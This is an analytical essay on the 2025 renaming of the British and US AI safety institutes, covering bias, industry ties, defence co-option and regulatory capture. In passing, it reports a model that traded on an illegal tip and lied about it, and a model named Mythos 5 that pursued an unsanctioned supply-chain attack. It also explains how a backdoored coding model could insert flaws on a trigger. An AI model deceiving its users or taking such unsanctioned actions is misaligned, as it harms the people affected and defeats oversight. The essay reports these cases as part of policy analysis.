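The written statement is milder. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle did not use the phrase "loss of control" or call anything catastrophic. He repeated the passage from his letter about risks from the models themselves, which relies on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. He committed to keeping the subject but did not promise how many people would work on it. Ministers still included it in October 2025, when Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, listed "risks from autonomous systems" among AISI's subjects in an answer to a parliamentary question.

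### The dispute over bias

In the same press release, Kyle promised that AISI's work would not change and his department said that AISI would not focus on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* put the two statements side by side, and noted that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, had included social harms in its remit. Meyer added that AISI had invited grant applications for research on such subjects, including bias in systems for transport or emergency services and AI that manipulates public opinion.

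Kyle's promise was close to right if by "work" he meant AISI's testing of frontier models, because bias had not featured in the tests of April or November 2024, but it was wrong if he meant everything AISI was supposed to study, since the founding priorities included bias. It was also wrong because the new team would study fraud and images of child sexual abuse, which were not among those priorities. Critics mostly overlooked this change.

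The written statement's claim that the new name reflected what had "always" been the team's priorities is harder to defend, because the founding paper included societal impacts in AISI's work. The line that AISI's work "doesn't centre on" bias is true, but it would have been just as true in 2023, when the government was happy for AISI to study the subject.

Birtwistle was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of AISI's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that the public might turn against the technology if the government did nothing about such risks. He also said it was unclear whether anyone else in government would take over that work. Meyer asked the government about this and had received no answer when his article appeared.

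Kyle answered it ten days later, in the letter and the statement. His department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, the methods for checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. This answered only part of the question, because Kyle did not say that either programme would test frontier models for bias before release. AISI was well placed to run such tests because the developers already gave it early access, but after February 2025 it had, in effect, been told to look at other things.

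Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that if the government stopped paying attention to the data that companies use to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms. The four documents contain nothing about training data, so they do not address his objection.

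The other half of the exclusion, freedom of speech, is odder because AISI was hardly studying it. Nothing in AISI's founding priorities suggests that it ever had, although disinformation, which was on the first list, comes close. In Munich, Kyle justified the exclusion by saying that AISI's staff were scientists, "not politicians", and that judgements about speech and discrimination were not theirs to make. That may be a sensible division of labour, but measuring whether a model gives richer teenagers better career advice, as AISI had done, is an empirical task that doesn't require anyone to decide what people may say.

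Vance had also mentioned bias and free speech together three days earlier, when he promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict free speech. But he meant something different by "bias". His example was an image generator that showed George Washington as black. AISI had mostly looked for unequal treatment by sex or class, but its bias research had also covered image generators and could have caught the kind of failure Vance complained about.

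### Reactions from other directions

Some critics wanted AISI to keep a broader view of harm, but Ayesha Bhatti thought the government had not gone far enough in the other direction. Bhatti leads British and EU digital policy at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, she called for an "AI Solutions Institute" to help organisations put AI to use. The government had kept that job in AISI's parent department since 2023, and Kyle left it there.

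In Washington, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared little about the name change. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. He argued that a country can't be secure if its AI is unsafe.

In a statement that AI Now (2025) published, Khlaaf objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. Kyle didn't address her in his letter, but he described the joint work as an assessment of what models can do in science. That is quite different from approving them for military use, though he didn't rule out such approval.

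Parliament reacted more slowly. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, received Kyle's letter on 24 February, and the committee published it on 12 March (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). Her public criticism that month was about legislation.

The government quoted only one person from AISI, its chair, Hogarth. He said that the new team and closer ties with the national security community were "the next stage" of AISI's work on serious risks. Meyer asked him why AISI had given up work on societal risks, but published no reply from him. Hogarth's statement is poor evidence of what AISI's researchers thought.

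### The agreement with Anthropic

The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic. Kyle had signed it the day before for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed for the company. The government credited the agreement to the department's new Sovereign AI unit. AISI, which is part of the same department, did not sign it.

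Most of the agreement was about using AI. According to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI tools could improve people's access to online government information and services. They also hoped to work together on scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, support for start-ups and universities, and Anthropic's Economic Index, a dataset on how people use Claude at work. Under one clause, AISI would continue its joint research with Anthropic on the capabilities and security risks of AI. The agreement was voluntary, and the signatories wrote that it would not affect later government purchasing decisions. The government also wanted similar agreements with other AI companies.

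The Stack, a technology news site, noted in *UK gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* that AISI had tested Claude before its release only a few months earlier. It expected Anthropic's systems to become the default for British start-ups, which goes further than the text of the memorandum. After 13 February one department had a conflict of interest, because it was responsible both for finding Claude's weaknesses and for finding uses for Claude, and a bad test result would embarrass a partner of the minister in charge. Khlaaf's demand for evaluators insulated from industry partnerships applies directly here.

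Some of this conflict existed already, because AISI had always relied on developers' willingness to hand over models and the department had always been responsible for promoting AI. The agreement gave the department a specific company to work with in promoting it. The department later chose that company, Anthropic, to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, which would at first help people find work and training.

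In 2026 Clifford, who had written the January plan, also took a global lobbying job at Anthropic and meant to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah told the AI minister that this was "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what checks the government had made. Her letter was about ARIA and is not evidence that Anthropic influenced AISI's tests. But Clifford's new job makes co-option by industry a more plausible explanation, because one of the main people behind British AI policy went to work for a company that AISI tests.

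The agreement is much weaker evidence of co-option for defence, because the memorandum contains no military work. Anthropic did mention in its announcement that the data company Palantir was helping to bring Claude into classified American systems for intelligence analysis. But this was one of several examples of how governments used Claude, which also included a Swindon Borough Council tool that makes documents easier to read for people with learning disabilities.

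### Did Britain do it to please Washington?

Many observers thought so, though the three cited here inferred the motive from the sequence of events. Meyer wrote that AISI's revised mission appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Nine months later, Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described the refusal in Paris and the new name as steps in the same realignment with American priorities. Birtwistle also linked the two, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, but as signs of a move from safety to national security.

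Vance's speech can't have caused the whole announcement. Kyle made it only three days later, and by then his department had a new team ready with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic, which would have taken weeks at least. The timing would fit a longer process that began after Trump's election in November. The speech could have affected the wording, since an official can add a phrase about freedom of speech to a press release in an afternoon. That phrase is the best evidence in the documents that ministers had an American audience in mind, because it excluded a subject that AISI barely touched. But they may have been thinking of critics at home.

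The delay to Britain's AI bill suggests the same thing. The bill would have turned developers' voluntary promises to submit models for testing into a legal duty. In November 2024 Kyle said he would bring it in within a year. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) recounts that anonymous Labour sources told *The Guardian* the following February that ministers planned to hold the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. Onwurah said her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the bill had been delayed because Vance and Elon Musk had criticised European regulation. Kyle's department replied that it still intended to legislate and was refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment".

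Ministers repeated the promise in July 2025. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) reports that by November one of them had told the Lords she could not confirm when a bill would come. The delay is documented, but the reason given for it comes from unnamed sources who were not discussing the renaming. If they were right, it is more likely that the same ministers chose AISI's new name for a similar reason. But the government had just adopted a plan for growth, which gave it a separate reason to delay a law that technology companies might dislike.

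Politicians in Washington were already divided over the word "safety" before Trump returned. Axios noted that in 2024 a congressional committee approved a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". British officials could therefore have expected "safety" to become an awkward word in America while Biden was still president.

Some of what Kyle did is hard to explain as an attempt to please the administration. He called loss of control catastrophic when Vance was mocking safety concerns, and he relied on a report with "AI Safety" in its title. He praised American companies for taking security seriously, but immediately added that Britain had to scrutinise all models, wherever they came from. If he was trying to satisfy Washington, he did so on vocabulary and bias but conceded very little on testing.

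Downing Street's denial doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned the Paris declaration and came three days before the new name was announced. American politics probably influenced the choice of word and the mention of free speech, but AISI had already moved away from work on bias for its own reasons. The available evidence doesn't show when officials first proposed "security". A date in the weeks after Trump's victory would strongly support the realignment explanation.

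## April 2025: the argument that safety has been co-opted for defence

In April, Khlaaf returned to the subject with a longer and more general argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written with her AI Now colleague Sarah Myers West (Khlaaf and West, 2025). They claim that the public should decide how much risk to human life is acceptable, but that AI developers and "AI safety" organisations have taken over that decision. They expect this to leave armed forces with unreliable systems. They mainly criticise American defence policy and the developers' own safety frameworks. They write very little about the two government institutes, so anyone who uses the argument against AISI or the US centre has to extend it.

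### Who decides how safe is safe enough

A risk threshold depends on a society's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept. Engineers can estimate how likely a reactor is to kill people, but they cannot calculate how many deaths are too many. Khlaaf and West take this distinction from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. He saw signs of autocracy in a society that also lets its experts decide how much risk is acceptable.

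He also distinguished individual from collective measures of harm. By an individual measure, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, but a collective measure counts only the total, which is the same. Starr thought democracies used a mixture of both, while autocracies and armies leaned towards the collective one. Khlaaf and West see the same leaning in the argument that America must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China, because its proponents accept likely deaths among soldiers and civilians in return for a national advantage.

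In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, for example, Starr (1981) suggested an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people. He considered this about equal to the ordinary risks of daily life. He also proposed a much lower target for designers, to allow for errors in the estimates.

Khlaaf and West quote the lower target as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but a risk of 10⁻⁸ is one in 100 million, or 0.01 deaths a year per million. The error, which doesn't affect the argument about AI, comes from Starr, whose abstract contains both figures. In *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1982), Solomon and Nelson took him to mean 10⁻⁸, which is probably correct.

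### How nuclear power got its thresholds

A bigger problem is that Khlaaf and West offer Starr's number as an example of a threshold produced by broad democratic deliberation. But Starr worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, and his approach relied heavily on the industry's financial interest in protecting its plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a different rule.

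It also took a long time. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of the usual American type of reactor until 1975. Before then, regulators licensed plants on the judgement that they posed no "undue risk". The commission's advisers recommended numerical goals in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The commission then held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, asked for public comment, tried out a draft for two years and settled on a final policy in 1986. Under that policy, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death. If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, for example, the limit would be one in 2 million. The commission did not allow this goal to be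 the sole basis for licensing a plant.

Experts disagreed widely, and their proposed limits on how often a reactor core might melt differed by a factor of 9,000. In a review for RAND, an American research organisation, Solomon and Nelson examined about 90 proposed criteria and called the choice among them "highly subjective". They also suspected that the gap between Starr's upper limit and his design target, a factor of 10,000, was wide enough to defeat the purpose of having a number. Cole and Withey (1981) doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold.

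This history undermines the idea that AI developers abandoned settled thresholds from the early Cold War. But it supports the more important claim that a public body should set the thresholds after hearing from people outside the industry. No public body has done this for AI. Khlaaf and West admit that it could take years or decades, which leaves open what anyone should do about AI in the meantime.

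### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and West argue that developers have filled the gap with their own risk tolerances and have justified them by pointing to a race with China and the risk of human extinction. The articles they cite include one that Dario Amodei of Anthropic co-wrote in January 2025 about keeping America's advantage in AI, and another by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt that compares the risk of superintelligent AI to that of nuclear weapons. Khlaaf and West find it ironic that people who make this comparison ignore the methods engineers developed for nuclear risk.

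They use the term "safety revisionism" for keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what the words mean. To an engineer, a safe system is one that doesn't harm people, the environment or important equipment when used for a particular purpose. AI developers often use "safety" to mean alignment, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. A translation model could be perfectly aligned and still be unsafe in the engineer's sense if it got one word wrong in an intercepted phone call and an army acted on the mistake.

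A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The safety threshold is set before the case is made. An engineer might have to show that an emergency shutdown system will fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead uses the safety case to help set the threshold, which Khlaaf and West consider backwards. They also criticise the "affirmative case", in which a developer argues that its models won't undermine safety measures or cause "large-scale catastrophe". Without a numerical threshold or a definition of catastrophe, it is hard to see what evidence could disprove such a claim.

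The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity, it means staging an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use it to mean trying to make a model produce harmful outputs, then adjusting the safeguards. The closest equivalent in safety engineering is stress testing, which checks how a system behaves at the limits of its intended use. A general-purpose model has no specific intended use, so nobody can say where those limits are.

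In his Paris speech, Vance contrasted hand-wringing about safety with building reliable power plants, but power plants are reliable largely because of safety engineering. Khlaaf and West think he could dismiss the word "safety" so easily because AI developers had cut it off from its history in engineering. They may be right, although a politician who opposed regulation might well have mocked it anyway.

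### From vocabulary to the battlefield

The harm would come through "duty holders", the defence term for people responsible for managing a risk. A duty holder who hears that a model has a safety case may assume that it meets the usual military standard, and approve it. Khlaaf and West give Task Force Lima as an example of weak evaluation. The US Defense Department set up this group to create a framework for evaluating general-purpose models before deployment. The group focused on what the models could do, and ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

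Their most serious example is Gaza, where Israeli forces used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, despite evidence that the models perform poorly in Arabic. The results could feed into other systems that recommended targets, so errors could accumulate. If three systems are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 73% of the time. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), Khlaaf added that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendation without checking it.

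These examples are good evidence that armed forces use AI without enough testing, but much weaker evidence that misleading vocabulary is the reason. Khlaaf and West describe no case in which an official approved a system because they were misled by a developer's "safety case", and an army in a hurry may skip tests whatever the developers call them. Some officials clearly weren't misled, since Khlaaf and West themselves mention that the US Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations.

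### How much of this applies to the institutes

Khlaaf and West name the British institute once, after discussing Task Force Lima, as an example of other governments taking "similar approaches". They cite the February press release and a 2024 post about safety cases by AISI's Geoffrey Irving. They mention the US centre only through citations of NIST's announcement of the TRAINS Taskforce, which they group with other examples of capability evaluations and red-teaming.

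The comparison with Task Force Lima is loose. Lima was meant to work out how the American military could use these models. The February press release included no such job for AISI, and NIST set up the TRAINS Taskforce to manage risks. Irving's post is more relevant because it shows that AISI had adopted one of the disputed terms, but a laboratory can study safety cases without using one to approve anything.

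In her February statement, Khlaaf (2025) addressed AISI directly and was more measured. She connected its defence partnership with announcements by major AI companies that they were adapting frontier models for national security. She warned that these models have inherent cyber vulnerabilities and that adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. Because these flaws have no easy fix, she welcomed scrutiny by AISI only if it was independent of industry and did not give the systems a premature "clean chit" (a clean bill of health). She thought leaders who pressed ahead regardless would risk undermining national security, and that AI's supposed benefits could not justify that risk.

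She thought a rigorous and independent AISI that examined military AI would be useful, so she wasn't asking AISI to stay out of defence.

### Testing for threats and approving military use

Whether the argument reaches the institutes depends on the difference between two jobs:

| | Testing for threats | Approving a military system |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could this model help an attacker, or act against its operators? | Is this system reliable enough for this task? |
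| Object of the test | A general-purpose model, often with reduced safeguards | The whole system, including its data, equipment and operators |
| Bad result | The model is very good at something dangerous | The system fails more often than the threshold allows |
| Typical methods | Question sets, simulated hacking, stand-in tasks | Technical trials, war games, exercises with live forces, checks after deployment |
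| Who acts on the result | The developer, and possibly ministers | The duty holder |

A test result showing that a model quickly finds flaws in software is worrying to AISI but attractive to military hackers. Threat tests could therefore help armed forces choose a model, even though they don't show that it is reliable.

AISI has repeatedly declined the role of approving AI systems. According to a summary by the trade association techUK (2024), it never intended to use its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". AISI has also written that the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification. In the United States, the October 2024 memorandum left decisions about AI systems for the government's own national security use to the agencies that wanted them.

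The clearest evidence that an institute had started approving military systems would be a written request for it to judge whether a named system was fit for a named military task. Its tests could also be evidence. An institute that measured errors in translating battlefield radio traffic, and compared them with a pass mark, would no longer be looking for threats. Joint research on dual-use science, or a defence department's seat on a taskforce, would not be enough evidence, because threat testing also needs military expertise.

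If a defence official cited an institute's results as grounds for using a model, the institute could also end up approving systems without changing its tests. This comes closest to the "clean chit" that Khlaaf feared. AISI's disclaimers would show that the official had misused the results, but they wouldn't prevent the misuse.

Even then, Khlaaf and West would be right about co-option only if an institute accepted weaker evidence than armed forces demand for other equipment. An institute that tested a targeting system against a strict, published failure rate and rejected the system would be doing roughly what they want. The evidence can in principle be compared, because the US military has a general standard for system safety and the British Ministry of Defence has rules on safety cases for aircraft.

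Military standards are at risk whether or not the institutes are involved. Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous military systems by 2030. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) was still urging the government to invest in mandatory testing and be open about how it uses the technology.

### The case for the institutes and for research on catastrophe

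Defenders can reply that governments created the institutes partly so that developers would not be the only judges of their own models. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in AISI's founding paper that governments have a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". AISI's scientists also do more or less what Starr thought technologists should do: they measure risks and leave the decision to others. But the developer then decides whether to release a model, and no elected body has set a threshold for release. Khlaaf and West are right to object to that, but AISI didn't cause it. They want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and judges to set thresholds, and those bodies would need someone to supply the measurements.

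Thresholds also suit accidents better than attacks. When the NRC issued its draft goals in 1983, it left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. An institute that tests whether a model can help with chemical weapons has the same difficulty, because it can measure the model's capability but not how many terrorists will try to use it. The evidence may only allow the institute to report the capability, without a probability of harm.

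Khlaaf and West accept that evaluating capabilities can be constructive, but they deny that misuse is a safety hazard in the engineer's sense. If they are right, "security" is a more accurate name than "safety" for much of AISI's testing, and the British renaming corrected a small part of the revisionism they complain about. This would probably not reassure them much, because they also warn that security threats and safety hazards interact, so putting the threats first will cause more failures.

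Their April 2025 description of loss-of-control concerns as speculative and unverifiable has held up less well. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank in Washington, treats misalignment as a risk to national security systems that goes beyond unreliability. Misalignment can arise during training without any enemy involvement, and it may get worse as models become more capable. A military certifier who looked only for conventional failures could miss it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software or services that others rely on). One incident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but it means these concerns are no longer speculative.

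Not all "AI safety" organisations supported the turn to security either. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group worried about catastrophic risk, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on the day of Kyle's speech, warning that the new name reflected a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus".

### Critics who start from regulatory capture

Other critics make no claim about armed forces but distrust the institutes' position because they worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the agency that oversees it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that make capture more likely, including rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. All three are present in AI. Neither institute is a regulator, but both depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models.

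*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) applies the worry to evaluators, warning of "industry and ideological capture". Companies decide when to invite evaluators in and control the terms, and evaluators increasingly work inside the companies as "embedded" assessors. Khlaaf's demand for insulation from industry reflects a similar concern, but without a legal right of access, an evaluator that kept its distance from developers would have to wait for models to be released. The AI Security Institute has instead chosen to work with industry, and in October 2026 it set out how it would do so on technical best practice.

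*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) defines "evaluator capture" as the risk that comes from depending on revenue from the firms under evaluation. In the paper's simulation of an evaluator that becomes a fee-collecting company, average safety fell slightly, but two runs are too few to establish anything. Taxpayers fund AISI and the US centre, so this form of capture hardly applies to them. It could be a serious problem for the private auditors that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes as a way to avoid relying entirely on governments, if developers paid the auditors' fees.

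There is also some evidence against capture in Britain. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AISI's accountability as adequate, because its published evaluations and open-source testing platform provide more transparency than any voluntary scheme. The paper also records that Parliament has questioned AISI's independence.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries more about the state than about the companies. He accepts that advanced AI poses national security risks that governments should take seriously, but he fears that security measures will put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants power divided between intelligence and civilian agencies, the executive and the legislature, and government and outside organisations. An institute could be insulated from industry, as Khlaaf demands, and still not divide power as Leicht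 wants if only people working in national security saw its results.

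## January to June 2025: the US institute is renamed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute to help carry out that order, but the revocation did not close the institute. The order was one of 78 executive actions that Trump cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and most of the others were unrelated to technology.

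The October 2024 memorandum, which contained the most detailed list of the institute's duties, stayed in force for the time being. Trump did not revoke it that day but told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind.

Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made it national policy to strengthen American dominance in AI, and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Officials had to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order, and suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. They also had 180 days, until late July, to write an action plan. Neither of Trump's orders mentioned the institute, but it was an obvious candidate for the review.

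### Departures and planned cuts

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that the administration's plans for the institute were unclear. *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs* (Whitford, 2025) noted that Kelly had helped write the revoked order as an economic adviser to Biden. Someone with that background would probably have left under any Republican president, so her departure is weak evidence of what the administration wanted from the institute.

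NIST had no permanent director either. Laurie Locascio had left at the start of the year to lead the American National Standards Institute, a private standards organisation. Craig Burkhardt was still acting director in June, when he presented seven leadership changes to NIST's advisory committee, six of them acting appointments, according to slides from NIST (2025). The institute probably had few senior people to argue for it inside the government.

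On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would target workers on probation, which usually lasts for a federal employee's first year. The institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, concluded that the institute was "effectively done for".

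That was wrong, since the institute still existed in May and Lutnick kept it in June. The reports are good evidence that the administration planned large cuts and that the institute was vulnerable to them, but much weaker evidence that anyone wanted to close it, because the administration was firing probationary workers across the government. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) left open whether the institute's staff were targets because of the subject of their work or because they were the easiest to fire, but noted that nobody from the institute had been invited to the Paris summit.

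Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* later gave a more precise figure of 497 planned layoffs, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the programme that subsidises American chip factories. The article gives no separate figure for the institute and covers only planned layoffs, so it doesn't show how many of the institute's staff lost their jobs.

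The cuts also fitted badly with what Howard Lutnick had said at his confirmation hearing about three weeks earlier. He praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and called the agency's work on cybersecurity standards a "light-touch model" for AI. He wanted the United States to set standards that the rest of the world would follow. The word "standards" later appeared in the centre's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new role abroad was close to what he had described.

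### New wording for research partners

In early March, NIST sent an updated research agreement to members of the institute's consortium of outside organisations. According to Biometric Update, NIST told the scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had strongly encouraged them to contribute ways of finding and correcting model behaviour that discriminates by, for example, sex, race, age or wealth.

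Biometric Update quoted the three phrases but did not reproduce the agreement. It linked the change to Trump's January order without quoting anyone at NIST on the reason. Whitford (2025) offers some independent support for the link, writing a month later in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

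The agreement covered what NIST asked of its partners, not what the institute's own scientists tested. Their published joint test with AISI in November 2024 had not covered bias. The March wording is therefore strong evidence that officials had turned against certain terms and a line of outside research, but weak evidence that the institute's own testing changed. It also shows that NIST was dropping the phrase "AI safety" from agreements three months before Lutnick dropped it from the institute's name.

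The consortium kept "safety" in its own name for another year. The National (2026) reported that NIST renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium at the end of May 2026 and gave it six task groups on measurement and evaluation, along with goals that included innovation and adoption. NIST expected much of the consortium's previous work to continue.

Conservatives outside the administration were interested in the same vocabulary. On 7 March 2025 the legal group Alliance Defending Freedom requested institute records from January 2023 to the day of Trump's inauguration that contained terms such as "misinformation", "disinformation" or "harmful bias" (ADF, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz, investigating a non-profit called the Future of Privacy Forum, objected to its membership of a consortium that had asked members to promote AI "fairness", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz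 Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. The request and the investigation help to explain why Lutnick would complain about "censorship" when he renamed an institute that mostly tested models for hacking and weapons knowledge, though neither is evidence that the institute censored anyone.

### Who wanted to keep the institute

Technology companies were among the institute's most consistent supporters. Before the 2024 election, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the institute a permanent legal basis. Two more senators from each party cosponsored it. More than 45 technology organisations wrote in support, warning that America could otherwise lose its lead to countries developing their own AI measurements and standards (Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators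 Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*). Americans for Responsible Innovation signed a letter to Congress in support of the institute alongside Amazon and two large trade associations, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and BSA. ITI also praised the prominent role that Biden's memorandum gave the institute, and hoped for joint research and better cybersecurity for AI systems (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi's *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, 2024).

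After the election, the same industry made its case in terms that suited the new administration. On 10 March 2025, a group of associations wrote to Lutnick about NIST's AI work as a whole, reminding him that it had begun in Trump's first term. The Software & Information Industry Association organised the letter, according to i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies that also signed it. The associations accepted that the administration was considering changes to staff and programmes, and asked it to use NIST's expertise in standards while doing so (i2Coalition, *Advancing American AI Leadership*, 2025). MeriTalk, which covers government technology, counted eight signatories and quoted their warning that "downsizing" the agency could harm the American AI industry's ability to lead.

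The most specific request came on 15 May, when 24 organisations asked congressional appropriators to give NIST another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, in a letter published by Public Knowledge (2025). NIST had asked for the same sum in March 2024, when Biden was president. Under existing law, it could spend up to $10 million a year on the institute. Congress had cut the agency's overall budget by more than 10% in 2024 and kept it at that level. Trump's first outline budget had a single line for NIST and did not mention the agency's AI work.

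The signatories, who otherwise had little in common, included Anthropic, the Center for AI Policy, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Foundation for American Innovation. They used the institute's old name throughout their letter but did not ask Congress to protect the name.

A developer can gain a lot from a government tester that can't block a release. The tester has expertise that a company can't easily hire, some of it classified, and a favourable result could help the company resist stricter rules. Anthropic's signature therefore gives some support to the co-option explanation, since Anthropic was lobbying for the budget of an institute that tested its models. However, a fair-housing group and an organisation worried about catastrophe asked for the same thing, and neither had such an interest.

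Safety advocates also objected to the cuts on grounds of national security and competition with China. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that the cuts would save a trivial amount and deprive the country of the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called them "a gift to China". Jim Secreto, who had been deputy chief of staff to Lutnick's predecessor, told Axios that even an administration that wanted a different policy would do best to keep and expand the technical staff.

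In Congress, the name had weaker support than the institute. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said in February that he would reintroduce his Biden-era bill to rename the institute, so the idea of dropping "safety" was not Trump's alone. The offices of four senators who had led bipartisan work on AI, including Young's, declined to comment to Axios on the threatened cuts.

### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

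Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about seven weeks before the action plan was due, and said he was acting under Trump's direction. The centre would stay inside NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed six functions for it.

The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. This had been the old institute's core job. The department let the centre make agreements with private evaluators too, and dropped Biden's instruction to test models before release. The omission seems to have had little practical effect. The centre went on to test unreleased models, and its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running in May 2026 under updated terms, according to Axios'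 *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

In these evaluations the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three normally involve a malicious person. The department did not define "demonstrable", but presumably meant to exclude dangers that nobody can yet show in a test. That wouldn't necessarily exclude loss of control, because Apollo Research had already shown AISI a model that traded on an illegal tip and lied about it. The words "such as" also left the list open. A director could therefore have justified testing for deception, but the department had not instructed the centre to do it.

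The centre would also write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards. The scope of this work depends on what "security" means. In the October 2024 memorandum, the White House (2024) had defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage. It had defined "AI safety" much more broadly, to cover harm from malicious use, failures, accidents and unintended behaviour. If the Commerce Department was using Biden's definition of security, the centre's guidance would now deal only with attacks on AI systems. But the department may well have used the word more loosely, as Kyle had in Munich.

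Two of the centre's functions concerned foreign AI. The first was to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and to assess the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The second was to look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. For example, a coding model might write sound software until it encounters a certain company's name, then insert a flaw that an attacker can use.

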